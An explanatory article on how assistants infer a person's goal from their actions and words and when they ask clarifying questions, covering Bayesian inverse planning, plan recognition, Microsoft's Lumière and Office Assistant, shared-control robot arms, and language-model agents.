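# Inferring a person's goal from their actions and asking when it is unclear

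## What it means to infer a goal and to ask about it

Goal inference means using a person's actions, words or both to work out what they are trying to achieve. Researchers also call it intent inference or goal recognition, and they use the term plan recognition when they want to infer the steps as well as the goal. Any assistant, meaning a system that acts to help someone, has to do some goal inference because people seldom say everything they want. Examples include a household robot, a help feature in a spreadsheet and an AI agent that edits files and sends messages. An assistant that can't tell what someone wants may ask, but a question takes up the person's time and can break their concentration.

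Someone making breakfast takes a box of oats out of the cupboard, sets some fruit next to it and says nothing. They could be making hot oatmeal, a cold parfait layered with yogurt, or a smoothie. A helper should warm milk for oatmeal, fetch yogurt and a glass for a parfait, or get out the blender for a smoothie, but it can't yet tell which one the person wants. It can wait to see what the person does next. If they reach for a saucepan, they probably want oatmeal. The helper can also ask, or it can guess and pour hot milk over the oats, which nobody can undo if the person wanted a parfait.

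This scene raises three questions. How does a helper who sees oats and fruit assign a probability to each breakfast? What goes wrong when nobody can list the possible goals in advance, because the person might be baking granola bars, packing a lunch, or clearing out the cupboard? And can the helper learn what watching doesn't reveal by asking a question that barely disturbs the person?

### What the helper does not know

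The silent cook may know that they want a smoothie but not have said so. Most of the early research dealt with this situation. Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1982) observed in *Beyond question answering* that people who ask a computer questions expect it to respond to goals and plans they have not stated.

A person may also say something without making their goal clear. *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue* (Blaylock, 2001) gives an example in which someone asks a robot, "Do you have a watch?" without saying why. Giving the time suits a person who has glanced at a bare wrist, naming the brand suits a person who is arguing with a friend about what watches robots wear, and just answering yes suits a person trapped in a burning room who needs parts for an escape device.

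Requests to AI agents have the same gaps. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for such agents, distinguishes missing information from ambiguous information, and gaps in the goal from gaps in the context the agent needs to carry it out. "Make me something with these" leaves the goal open, while "put the berries on my oatmeal" leaves a gap in the context if the fridge holds two kinds. *AM-Bench* estimates that filling the gap would raise task completion by 15.4 percentage points when the goal was incomplete and by 8.0 points when the context was. An incomplete goal therefore seems to hinder agents more than incomplete context, at least in those tasks.

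The cook may also not have decided, in which case there is no goal yet for the helper to infer. Blaylock mentions a similar worry about tutoring software, that a student who is stuck may have no plan to recognise.

It also matters whether the person is acting for an audience. In *keyhole recognition* the person does not know that anyone is watching, or does not care. In *intended recognition* they arrange their actions so that the observer will understand, as Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, puts the distinction. Speech is mostly of the intended kind. The same action can carry different evidence in the two cases. A cook who wants a smoothie and wants the helper to know it would probably get the blender out first, so a bare counter counts somewhat against the smoothie. If the cook believes they are alone, the missing blender means a good deal less.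 (Blaylock notes a further kind, in which the person tries to hide the plan. An assistant will not often meet it.)

### Belief, entropy and cost

Most modern work represents the helper's view of what the person wants as a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible goal. The belief before an observation is the *prior*. If the person eats oatmeal most weekdays, the prior gives oatmeal a higher probability. The *likelihood* is how probable the observed action would be if a given goal were the true one. Getting out the oats is about equally likely under all three breakfasts, so it hardly changes their relative probabilities. Reaching for the blender is very likely if the person wants a smoothie and unlikely otherwise, so it changes the belief a lot. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood into the *posterior*, which then serves as the prior for the person's next action.

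The likelihoods usually come from assuming that people mostly, though not always, pick actions that serve their goal. This assumption is called *noisy rationality*. Without some assumption like it, a person's actions would not be evidence of their goal.

*Entropy* measures how spread out a belief is. If a person is equally likely to want any of three breakfasts, the entropy is about 1.58 bits. If the probabilities are 90, 5 and 5 percent, it is about 0.57 bits, and if the breakfast is certain, it is zero. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) used entropy to limit how much help an assistant can miss giving because it doesn't know the person's goal. Their assistant sees the state of the world and every action the person takes, but never the goal, which comes from a finite list, such as the dishes a person might cook in one of their examples. In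 a simplified version of the model, each well-chosen helping action earns one point. Fern and colleagues proved that an assistant that always makes the move that looks best right now will earn, on average, fewer points than one that knows the goal by no more than the entropy of its initial belief about the goal. With three equally likely breakfasts, it would miss at most about 1.6 chances to help on average.

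That sounds like very little, but the simplification assumes that an unhelpful action does no harm and that the person always accepts a helpful one. It leaves out harmful actions, such as pouring hot milk on the oats of someone who wanted a parfait.

An assistant therefore has to weigh the consequences of acting, waiting and asking separately from how uncertain it is about the goal. A wrong action may take a few seconds to repair, or it may ruin breakfast. Waiting can make the help come too late to be useful, and asking interrupts the person. An assistant that is very uncertain may still do well to act if the action is harmless, such as rinsing the fruit, which suits all three breakfasts. An assistant that is 90 percent sure may do well to ask if being wrong would be a disaster.

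### Plan recognition

The problem got the name "plan recognition" in the late 1970s, from work that was as much psychology as computing. Schmidt and Sridharan (1977) presented *Plan Recognition Using a Hypothesize and Revise Paradigm*, and a year later Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978), in *The plan recognition problem*, described BELIEVER, a program meant as a theory of how people understand what others are doing. In the experiments behind it, which Blaylock recounts, people read a sequence of actions and paused occasionally to summarise what the actor was doing. They gave a single guess rather than a list of possibilities, even when the evidence was thin, and made it vague when necessary, such as "John is getting something to eat." When a later action contradicted the guess, they replaced it. Most programs since then have instead started with many candidate goals and ruled them out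 as actions come in. A human helper in the kitchen would probably guess "breakfast" and keep that guess for a while, which is a reasonable strategy.

Kautz used logic to formalize how an observer rules out possible goals. In Kautz's "Cooking World", the cook and the observer share one small cookbook. If the observer sees water boiling, the cook must be making pasta, because only the pasta dishes in this cookbook involve boiling. In another example, the observer sees spaghetti, which could be served with marinara or pesto, and then marinara sauce, which could go on spaghetti or chicken. Assuming that the cook is making as few separate dishes as possible, the observer concludes that the dish is spaghetti marinara.

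Every step of that deduction is valid, but it works only because the cookbook contains every possible plan. In a real kitchen, the person boiling water may want tea. Kautz acknowledged this and recommended the method for domains where a designer can list all the ways of reaching a goal beforehand. Kautz also conceded that a probabilistic approach, unlike the logical one, can capture the fact that some plans are more likely than others to begin with. Given oats and fruit, the logical observer can report only "oatmeal or parfait or smoothie", however many mornings in a row the cook has eaten oatmeal.

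### Lumière and the Office Assistant

In 1993, Microsoft Research began a project that used the probabilistic approach to infer what users of office software were trying to do. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues describe it in *The Lumière Project* (1998). They first tested whether people could infer users' goals. They gave volunteers tasks in Excel and told them that an experimental help system would watch them and sometimes offer advice. The advice actually came from a human expert in another room, who could see the volunteer's screen but did not know the tasks.

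The experts could work out goals this way, but they found it hard. They were usually unsure, and sometimes they understood the goal only after a period of confusion. Bad advice did harm because volunteers took it seriously, even though they knew the system was experimental. Many started trying out whatever feature the expert had mentioned. The expert then took their use of that feature as proof of a correct guess and sent more advice in the same wrong direction. This is worse than an ordinary error because the helper's mistake distorts the evidence about the person's goal. With practice, the experts became more cautious and made their advice conditional, such as "if you are trying to do x, then...".

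The prototype for Excel covered about 40 kinds of problem. It used evidence such as a search through several menus, a sudden pause or an undone command, and it gave recent actions more weight than older ones. It separately computed what help the user might need and how likely the user was to want help at that moment. If that likelihood passed a threshold that the user could set, a small window appeared with a suggestion. If the user ignored it, the window displayed an apology and closed.

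The Office Assistant that Microsoft shipped in January 1997, whose default form was the paperclip Clippy, was much more limited than this. It covered far more goals, up to thousands in each program, but it used only a few recent actions and kept no record of the user's skill. It analysed words and actions separately. Microsoft also dropped the calculation of whether the user wanted help, so the assistant showed what it had inferred only on request. In Salon (1997), Horvitz played down the product's intelligence; it guessed at the user's question from keywords.

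Users nonetheless remember a paperclip that interrupted them. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, explains why in the Clippy chapter of his memoir *Hardcore Software*. Anyone who opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name and pressed return got the message "Looks like you're trying to write a letter." Sinofsky calls this the one real mistake. The message seems to have come from a fixed trigger rather than Bayesian inference.

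People disagree about what the failure proves. According to Sinofsky, the researcher behind the Bayesian part later told *The Economist* that Microsoft had used too little of the technology. Sinofsky himself thinks the technology was not good enough, because Office had too many commands and offered too many choices at once. Nobody seems to have tested the full Lumière design against the shipped one, so the dispute is unresolved, though the experts' struggles with Excel lend Sinofsky some support. On the letter prompt, the most hated feature, the researchers have the stronger case. A person who types "Dear" and a name is very probably writing a letter, but did not need help with it, and Horvitz and colleagues had separated goals from needs in their model for this reason.

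Testing did not catch the problem. Office 97 went through more than 25,000 hours of usability studies, according to Horvitz's page on the *Lumiere Project*, and Sinofsky recalls that participants mostly liked the character. Microsoft (2001) announced that Office XP would come with the Assistant switched off and, according to its support site, removed the Assistant from Office 2007 onward.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) lists twelve principles for programs in which either the user or the software can take the initiative. Several seem to address the faults of Microsoft's paperclip assistant. Under these principles, software should weigh the likely benefits and harms of acting on an uncertain guess, consider when the user can spare attention, and be easy to dismiss. It should ask about important uncertainties, but take into account the bother of a needless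 question. It should also choose a smaller action it can get right over a larger one based on a guess.

The accompanying program, LookOut, read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment, depending on that probability and the drawbacks of each option. If the message did not specify a day, LookOut showed the whole week.

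### Language-model agents

When LookOut guessed wrong, it opened an unwanted calendar window. An agent built on a language model can run commands, change files and place orders in sequence, and each step may be based on the same misreading of the request. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) argues that agents should ask before acting because premature tool use can lead to irreversible mistakes.

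Current agents do not reliably ask when their goal is unclear. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers stopped agents partway through a task, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and let the model either take another action or ask the user a question. GPT-5.6-Sol continued without asking in 81.3 percent of responses in a simulated household, 36.7 percent in a simulated science lab and 94.6 percent in a simulated online shop. Some of these decisions may have been reasonable, because the agent could still see its earlier actions, which can reveal the goal.

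An agent can also state an assumption and proceed without asking. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies agents that search the web and write long reports, lists this as one of three kinds of response to an incomplete request. In the other two, the agent asks or shows no sign of having noticed a gap. Stating the assumption saves the user from having to answer a question, but if the assumption is wrong and the user first sees it at the top of the finished report, they have already waited for the whole report.

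*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on instructions for managing computer systems and found that they asked more questions when it was less clear which object the user meant. They did not ask more when the user's intention was vaguer or when a mistake could do more damage. An agent that sees several failed jobs can ask which one to delete. A vague intention gives it no such list of options, and at the vaguest level the agents guessed or stopped without asking.

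## Computing a goal from observed actions

When people plan, they start from a goal and work out which actions will reach it. *Inverse planning* runs the same reasoning backwards. The assistant takes each goal on its list, computes what a person with that goal would probably do, and compares this with what the person actually did. Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a belief:

P(g | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, g)

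Here g is a goal, aₜ is the action the person took at step t, and sₜ is the state of the world just before it, such as what is on the counter and what is in the pan. P(g) is the prior, and each later factor is the likelihood of one action. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The assistant computes the right-hand side for every goal and divides each result by the total so the probabilities add to one.

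The likelihoods come from noisy rationality, which in mathematical form is

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′, g))

Q(s, a, g) is the value of taking action a in state s for someone who wants g. It is usually the negative of the time or effort needed to take that action and then continue sensibly to the goal. The sum runs over every action a′ that the person could have taken. β (beta), which is zero or more, sets how reliably the person picks the better action. Roboticists call someone who chooses this way *Boltzmann-rational*.

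### Yogurt or boiling water

In the earlier example of the silent cook, oats and fruit are on the counter. Based on past mornings, the helper gives oatmeal a probability of 0.5, a parfait 0.3 and a smoothie 0.2. The cook can now take yogurt, which helps with a parfait or a smoothie, or boil water, which helps with oatmeal. An unhelpful action takes 2 extra units of effort, a helpful one takes none, and β is 1.

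Someone who wants oatmeal takes the yogurt with probability e⁻² / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.12, and boils water with probability 0.88. Someone who wants either of the other two breakfasts takes the yogurt with probability 0.88 and boils water with probability 0.12. In this example, the person takes the yogurt.

| Breakfast | Prior | Likelihood of taking yogurt | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
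| Oatmeal | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Parfait | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Smoothie | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Oatmeal has gone from the most likely goal to the least likely, but the helper is almost as uncertain as before, with the entropy of its belief falling only from 1.49 to 1.38 bits. Yogurt suits a parfait and a smoothie equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at three to two, as in the prior. If the person reached for the blender, the helper could tell the two apart.

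With β near 0, the person acts almost at random, so the helper learns almost nothing from the yogurt and the posterior stays close to the prior. At β = 0.1, it is 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22. With a very large β, the person practically never takes a wrong step, and the posterior goes to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. But if the helper assumes that people never take a wrong step and the person then also puts water on to boil, no breakfast on the list explains both actions. Every product is zero, and the helper cannot compute a posterior. With β = 1, the two actions cancel out and the posterior returns to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

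A value of β is meaningful only relative to the units of cost. Doubling every cost and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a β from one experiment does not carry over to another that measures effort differently.

### Plan recognition as planning

The costs in the kitchen example are invented, but for a real task the assistant needs a way to get them. Older programs avoided this problem by relying on a library of plans, like Kautz's cookbook. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) replaced the library with a planner, a program that takes a description of the available actions and finds a low-cost sequence of them that reaches a given goal. Their method kept a goal only if some optimal plan for it contained the observed actions. This has the same weakness as a very large β, since a single wasted step can eliminate the true goal.

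A year later Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), swapped the yes-or-no test for probabilities. The planner runs twice for each goal G. One run finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O, and the other finds the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the cost of the plan that fits minus the cost of the plan that doesn't, then

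P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−β Δ)

The planner has to look for plans that don't fit the observed actions because an action is stronger evidence for a goal that would be harder to reach without it. Suppose someone on a grid can't move diagonally and first moves one square up. They may be heading for a spot straight above, one up and to the left, or one up and to the right. The move is efficient in all three cases, but a person going straight up would need two extra moves to avoid it, while a person going to either of the other spots could have started sideways without lengthening the route. With equal priors and β = 1, the spot straight above has a probability of about 0.47 and the others about 0.27 each. Similarly, if a smoothie turns out as well with milk as with yogurt but a parfait needs yogurt, taking yogurt should favour the parfait, which the simple table above could not show.

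The probabilistic version can handle indirect routes. In one example, a person walks towards one of six goals, A to F, on an 11-by-11 grid that allows diagonal moves. No optimal plan for any goal would follow the person's roundabout route, so the 2009 method would have rejected all six. After six steps, the cost of reaching A was about 3.2 higher with the observed steps than without them. For C the difference was about 0.8, so C ranked higher. By step 11 the method had settled on E, the person's actual goal.

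Ramírez and Geffner also built a kitchen test, in which the program is given a person's actions, such as taking objects and using appliances, and must identify whether the person is making breakfast, lunch or dinner. After a tenth of the actions in the hidden plan, the program ranked the right meal first 88 percent of the time, and after half of them it always did. These figures are generous because they count ties for first place as successes. Even when given every action in the plan, the program ranked an average of between one and two of the three meals first.

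The likelihood formula is also a simplification, because it uses only the most efficient plan that contains the observed actions and the most efficient plan that doesn't, however many there are of each. If a goal has four equally efficient plans and only one contains the observed actions, those actions should be one-third as likely to occur as not, but the formula makes the two outcomes equally likely.

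### How people infer goals

Inverse planning is also a hypothesis about how people infer goals from the actions they observe. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested it with animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. Sixteen participants, who were told that the dot was an intelligent alien, rated 99 of these clips. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was.

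In some clips, a gap in a wall gives a shortcut to goal B, so an alien that walks around the wall instead is probably not going to B. Even when the alien's latest moves fitted A and B equally well, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B because of the earlier detour. Under a simple rule that uses only the latest move, A and B would be about equally likely.

Across all the clips, inverse planning with a goal that may change had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. A version with one fixed goal reached 0.82, and the latest-move rule reached 0.96. The simple rule does about as well as planning with a changing goal on most clips, so the evidence for planning comes from a small set of clips where the two predict different ratings.

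The other two experiments separated the models more clearly. When 16 people saw a whole path and judged the alien's goal at an earlier point, the changing-goal version scored 0.95, the latest-move rule 0.91 and the fixed-goal version 0.57. In the third experiment, 23 people watched an alien take several routes and predicted its route from a new starting place. A model with subgoals, or stops on the way, scored highest at 0.96, while the changing-goal version scored 0.54. Someone who passes the same corner wherever they start from probably means to stop there, but a model in which goals change at random cannot use that pattern to predict a new route.

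These results also make β harder to interpret, because its best-fitting value depends on whether the model allows the goal to change. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal version fitted best with β = 0.5 and the changing-goal version with β = 2. The fixed-goal version can only account for a change of mind as an error, which lowers β, and with a lower β each of the person's other actions provides less evidence about the goal.

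In the first two experiments, the possible goals were shown on the screen, marked with letters. More recent work has also used short lists. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), 60 people watched one move with some blocks and chose between two finished arrangements. Baker and colleagues give good evidence that people weigh a known set of goals roughly according to Bayes' rule. That evidence doesn't show where people get the set from, and participants in the BELIEVER experiments, who had no list, used a single guess instead.

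### Sharing control of a robot

Someone with a severe motor impairment may use a joystick to operate a robot arm. The joystick controls only two or three of the arm's six dimensions of movement at a time, so the person must keep switching *control modes*, for instance from moving the hand sideways to turning the wrist. In *shared control*, a computer infers which object the person is reaching for and blends its own commands with theirs.

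Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, update the belief continually as the arm moves. Their filter is

bₜ(g) ∝ P(θₜ | g) × Σ P(g | g′) bₜ₋₁(g′)

where bₜ(g) is the belief in goal g at time t, θₜ is the latest evidence, and g′ runs over the goals the person might have had a moment earlier. The term P(g | g′) allows for changes of mind. Jain and Argall set the chance of a change at 0.1 per update, so with three cups on the table, complete certainty about one cup becomes 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 before the next evidence arrives. No cup ever drops to zero, and the filter can recover if the person switches.

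One version of the filter uses only the distance from the robot's hand to each object. Another adds the joystick command and assumes the person is noisily rational, so an object becomes more likely the more closely the command matches what an automatic controller would do to reach it. The computer gives no help until the most likely goal's probability is more than 30 percentage points above the runner-up's. Its share of control then grows with the lead, up to 70 percent.

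In the tests, twelve able-bodied novices first watched the robot replay 30 recorded movements, eight of which changed target midway. They named the object they thought the robot was going for or said "not sure". The filter with joystick evidence was confidently right more of the time than the participants were. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because a fixed threshold determined when the filter counted as confident, while the participants decided for themselves and leaned towards "not sure". Their caution is useful here, since help towards the wrong cup can be worse than no help.

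The novices then drove the arm themselves. They finished faster and switched modes less often with help than without it, and they were faster still with the joystick evidence. But they did the unassisted trials first, then the distance-only version, then the joystick version, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) still treats this kind of filter as a standard component. The filter compares the person's commands against a separately trained controller for each goal.

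### Weak signals and useful movements

People who can't use a joystick may use a *sip-and-puff* device, a tube they blow into or suck on. It controls one dimension at a time, and its signals are sparse and noisy. *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control* (Gopinath, Thompson and Argall, 2022) adds two steps between what the person wants to do and what the computer receives. The person chooses the sip or puff they believe will produce a movement, and the device then registers a signal that may not be the one they intended. The filter adds up the probabilities of all the intentions that could have produced the registered signal, using error rates measured for each user beforehand.

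Such errors quickly weaken the evidence. Suppose a person puffs with probability 0.9 if they want the left cup and 0.1 if they want the right one, and one signal in five is registered as its opposite. A registered puff then favours the left cup by less than three to one, compared with nine to one if there were no errors.

The computer can learn more from such signals by arranging for the person to give them when they best distinguish between possible goals. If two cups stand side by side, a command to move left or right makes it nearly certain which cup the person wants, while a command to move up or down doesn't help. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020) uses this idea to choose the control mode. When the person requests a mode switch, the computer simulates a movement along each dimension, checks how far apart the goals' probabilities would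 end up, and switches to the mode that would separate them most.

The results with eight people were mixed. Participants using switches in a headrest pressed significantly fewer buttons with the mode-selection feature, but they did not finish sooner. They completed 148 of 160 trials with the feature and 94 of 96 without it. Some of them switched out of the mode the computer had chosen before giving any commands in it, so the computer got no new information about their goal.

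Gopinath and Argall also had to decide what should happen to the belief about the person's goal when commands stop, as they often do when someone is tired or changing modes. They made it drift back to equal probabilities, reasoning that evidence becomes less reliable with age. In simulation, their method was right 87.5 percent of the time while commands were coming in, against 87.4 percent for the ordinary recursive filter, so the two differ mainly in what they do when commands stop. It is not clear that the belief should drift back then, because a person who rests a hand in mid-reach most likely still wants the same cup.

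Gopinath and colleagues later had the computer move the robot as well as change its mode. They score each nearby position by the *mutual information* between the person's next signal and their goal, which is how much that signal should reduce the entropy of the belief on average. The person and the computer take turns. On its turn, the computer checks the entropy. If it is high, the computer moves the robot to the position where the next signal should be most informative, with a penalty for straying from the likely goals. If it is low, the computer moves the robot towards the most likely goal.

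Nine people used a sip-and-puff device to steer a simulated robot on a screen, with three or four possible goals. They worked with a computer that made informative movements on its turn and with one that always moved towards the most likely goal. With the first computer, people took fewer turns, switched modes less and finished sooner, and they succeeded in 93 percent of trials, compared with 90 percent with the second. They rated the first as quicker to work out what they wanted, but the second as better at helping them get there. A movement that reveals the goal may not bring the robot any closer to it, so it can take up time without advancing the task, as a spoken question does.

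### Combining words with actions

Everything so far has left the person silent. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a system called CLIPS that treats what a person says as a further kind of evidence. It assumes that the person has a plan for both parties, carries out their own part and may mention a piece of the assistant's part. For each possible goal, CLIPS works out such a joint plan by noisy rationality, lists the short commands that would summarise bits of it, and uses a language model to estimate how probable the person's words would be as a phrasing of each command. The weight of a goal is then

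prior × probability of the words given the plan × probability of the actions given the plan

with a new pair of factors at each step. Someone who sets out three plates and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" has not said how many. The plates make three of each far more probable than two or four.

CLIPS leaves its own actions out of this calculation. Including them would badly distort the result. For example, if a kitchen helper counted its own behaviour as part of the person's plan, then after standing still for a minute it would conclude that the person wanted a breakfast that needs no help.

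CLIPS chooses what to do by averaging the cost of each available action over the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities. In one test problem, the person asks CLIPS to unlock a red door, but there are two. CLIPS opens the one that leads to both of the gems the person might want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran tests in two simulated settings. Doors, Keys & Gems is a grid puzzle with 30 problems, where the person wants one of four gems and the assistant can fetch keys or open doors. VirtualHome is a simulated household with 25 problems, each with 6 to 12 possible tasks, such as setting a table. The researchers also showed Doors, Keys & Gems puzzles to 100 people, who picked the gems they thought the person was likely to want and said how the assistant should help. The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal.

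| Method | Doors, Keys & Gems | VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | not tested |
| Human raters | 0.67 | not tested |

Guessing among the four gems would score 0.25, so actions alone helped very little in the puzzle. They became useful when they could clarify an instruction. CLIPS's goal probabilities correlated with the average human ratings at 0.93, and its choices of how to help correlated at 0.96. It also chose better help than the average rater. In the puzzle, the assistants that used only words, only actions or a literal reading of the instruction took between 1.26 and 1.68 times as many steps to reach the goal.

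Some of this advantage comes from the design of the tests. The researchers wrote the problems so that words and actions would complete each other, and the simulated person working alongside the assistant followed a joint plan of the kind CLIPS assumes. Real people fit these assumptions less neatly. GPT-4V is also a model from 2023, so its near-random score doesn't show how current models would perform. The gap between CLIPS and its words-only version is better evidence, because the two differ only in whether they use the person's actions.

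### A list, a model and a computer

All these methods need someone to supply a list of goals and their priors. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) adds that they need past actions labelled with the goals behind them, which takes a lot of work, and that they tend to ignore habit. If every goal has the same prior at every hour, the time of day cannot help predict someone's 8 a.m. coffee. In the breakfast example, equal priors would have left the parfait and the smoothie tied at 0.47 after the yogurt.

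The model of the person consists of the costs, the value of β and any allowance for changes of mind. Jain and Argall used pilot data to fit a single β for all their users, and planned to fit one for each person later. A wrong model still produces a posterior, which may give one goal a very high probability.

Inferring goals this way can also take a lot of computation. Ramírez and Geffner's method solves two planning problems for every goal. In a puzzle where the program watches someone stack lettered blocks and must guess which of 20 words they are spelling, an optimal planner took between 20 and 35 minutes per case. A faster, cruder planner took under a minute, but the right word was never among those it rated most likely when a tenth of the actions were visible, and was among them only 73 percent of the time when all were visible. CLIPS reduces the computation by planning only around the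 current situation, but it still goes through every goal, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that this stops working when there are too many goals, plans and commands. The number of goals can grow quickly. If a person might want any combination of twelve chores, there are more than four thousand goals.

*MindZero* (2026) skips the calculation by training a model to produce likely goals and their probabilities directly from what it observes. Other systems only correct the person's individual movements without inferring a goal, though *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) notes that these may struggle with tasks unlike those in their training. More computing power would not help when the person's goal is missing from the list. The probabilities of the three breakfasts add up to one even if the person is packing a lunch, and a helper that sees them take the yogurt will still rank a parfait as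 the most likely goal.

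## Inferring goals when the possibilities cannot be listed

Suppose the person in the kitchen is packing a lunch, but the helper's list still contains only oatmeal, a parfait and a smoothie. The person takes yogurt, then a small jar, then a spoon. As before, someone picks an action that suits their goal with probability 0.88 and one that doesn't with probability 0.12. Yogurt suits a parfait or a smoothie, the jar suits only a parfait, and the spoon suits oatmeal or a parfait. After these three actions, the helper gives the parfait a probability of 0.96.

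Then the person screws the lid onto the jar. This suits none of the three breakfasts, so it has probability 0.12 under each. All three products shrink by the same factor, and dividing by the total cancels it out, so the belief doesn't change. The table shows what would have happened if the list had included a packed lunch with a prior of only 0.05.

| Goal | Lunch missing, before the lid | Lunch missing, after the lid | Lunch listed, before the lid | Lunch listed, after the lid |
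|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oatmeal | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Parfait | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Smoothie | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Packed lunch | – | – | 0.14 | 0.55 |

With lunch missing from the list, the entropy of the belief is about 0.28 bits, so a helper that asks only when its entropy is high would stay quiet and start layering fruit. Every goal on the list had made the lid improbable, which was a sign that a goal might be missing, but the division removed this information from the belief. A helper could keep track of how improbable the actions are under every listed goal, but it would need a standard of comparison, because people also do improbable things when they are distracted or make a mistake.

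Adding lunch by hand fixes only this case. The usual remedy is for the assistant to propose a short list of goals that might explain what it has seen, score them against the evidence, and replace the ones that score badly.

### Guesses that come and go

A *particle* is a guess with a weight attached, and a collection of particles can approximate a belief that would take too long to compute in full. Four years before CLIPS, *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to goals in an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). Each particle holds a possible goal and the plan the person may be following to reach it.

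SIPS assumes that people plan a limited distance ahead, carry out that part, and then plan again, so it too plans only as needed. It extends a particle's plan only when the person has reached the end of it or has ended up somewhere the plan doesn't cover. After each action, particles that predicted what happened gain weight relative to the others. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the algorithm copies those and drops the ones with little weight. It can also switch a particle to a goal that looks close to the current situation, which allows a discarded goal to be considered again.

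The assumption that people plan short-sightedly helps most when they fail. In one puzzle, someone who wants a blue gem behind two locked doors uses up a key to get nearer to it, and is then stuck. Ramírez and Geffner's method can't explain this because it assumes that the goal is still reachable. SIPS attributes the failure to not planning far enough ahead, and infers that the goal is the blue gem. When eight people judged ten routes, six of them inefficient or failed, SIPS's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with their average judgments, compared with 0.51 for a method based on noisy rationality.

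These tests still used fixed lists of 3 to 20 goals, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation. They also found SIPS accurate enough without the step that brings goals back, so the main accuracy figures don't measure that step's effect.

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, removed the list of possible goals. They used the puzzle in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, but allowed any English word of three to eight letters, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities depending on the blocks. At each step, the new version completes the letters already stacked, much as a phone completes a half-typed word. If the person puts *i* on top of *nk*, "pink" is a natural suggestion. If they then put *t* on top of the *p*, they would have to take the *t* off again to spell "pink". Planning backwards from that goal shows that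 the move would be a poor one, so "pink" drops out, whereas autocompletion alone would keep suggesting it.

A new suggestion gets the weight

P(goal, plan and actions) / Q(goal)

where Q is the probability that the proposer would come up with that goal. The division stops a goal from looking likely just because it springs to mind easily. If the proposer suggests one word four times as often as another, each suggestion of the first counts for a quarter as much.

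One hundred people played the same game, typing in guesses and deleting them as the blocks moved. With only two particles, the new SIPS scored 0.35 for similarity to people's guesses, where 1 means identical. A calculation over every possible word scored 0.31, autocompletion alone scored 0.30 to 0.32, and one half of the participants scored 0.44 against the other. Those gaps are small, but the puzzles designed so that an obvious completion made no sense gave more convincing evidence. In them, people and SIPS were both considerably more accurate than autocompletion. The good fit with two particles also resembles the single guesses in the BELIEVER experiments.

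An assistant might not want to copy people this closely, since they also stuck with misleading early guesses. Filtering also can't find a goal that the proposer never generates. In the word game, the proposer learned from word frequencies which letters tend to go together. A kitchen helper would need similar knowledge about jars, yogurt and lids.

### A language model that proposes goals

Language models have a lot of that knowledge. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) use one to propose goals in plain language and to score them. Their method, GOOD, which they first presented in 2024, works from conversation alone.

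To score a goal, GOOD prompts the model to play a person who has that goal and measures the probability the model assigns to the user's words. "I'd like something sweet" is more probable from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles. GOOD uses these probabilities as the likelihoods in Bayes' rule.

GOOD can also detect when its list may be missing the person's goal. The list always includes an "Unspecified Goal", for which the model plays a person without being told what they want. If the only other goals are cocoa and noodles and the user asks for something refreshing, the person with no stated goal is the most likely to have said it. This suggests that the list is missing something, so GOOD asks the model for new goals. It also removes goals that the model judges irrelevant or that have ranked last for several rounds. If the "Unspecified Goal" is still the most likely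 after the update, the assistant does nothing that round. Otherwise, it chooses actions based on several of the most likely goals.

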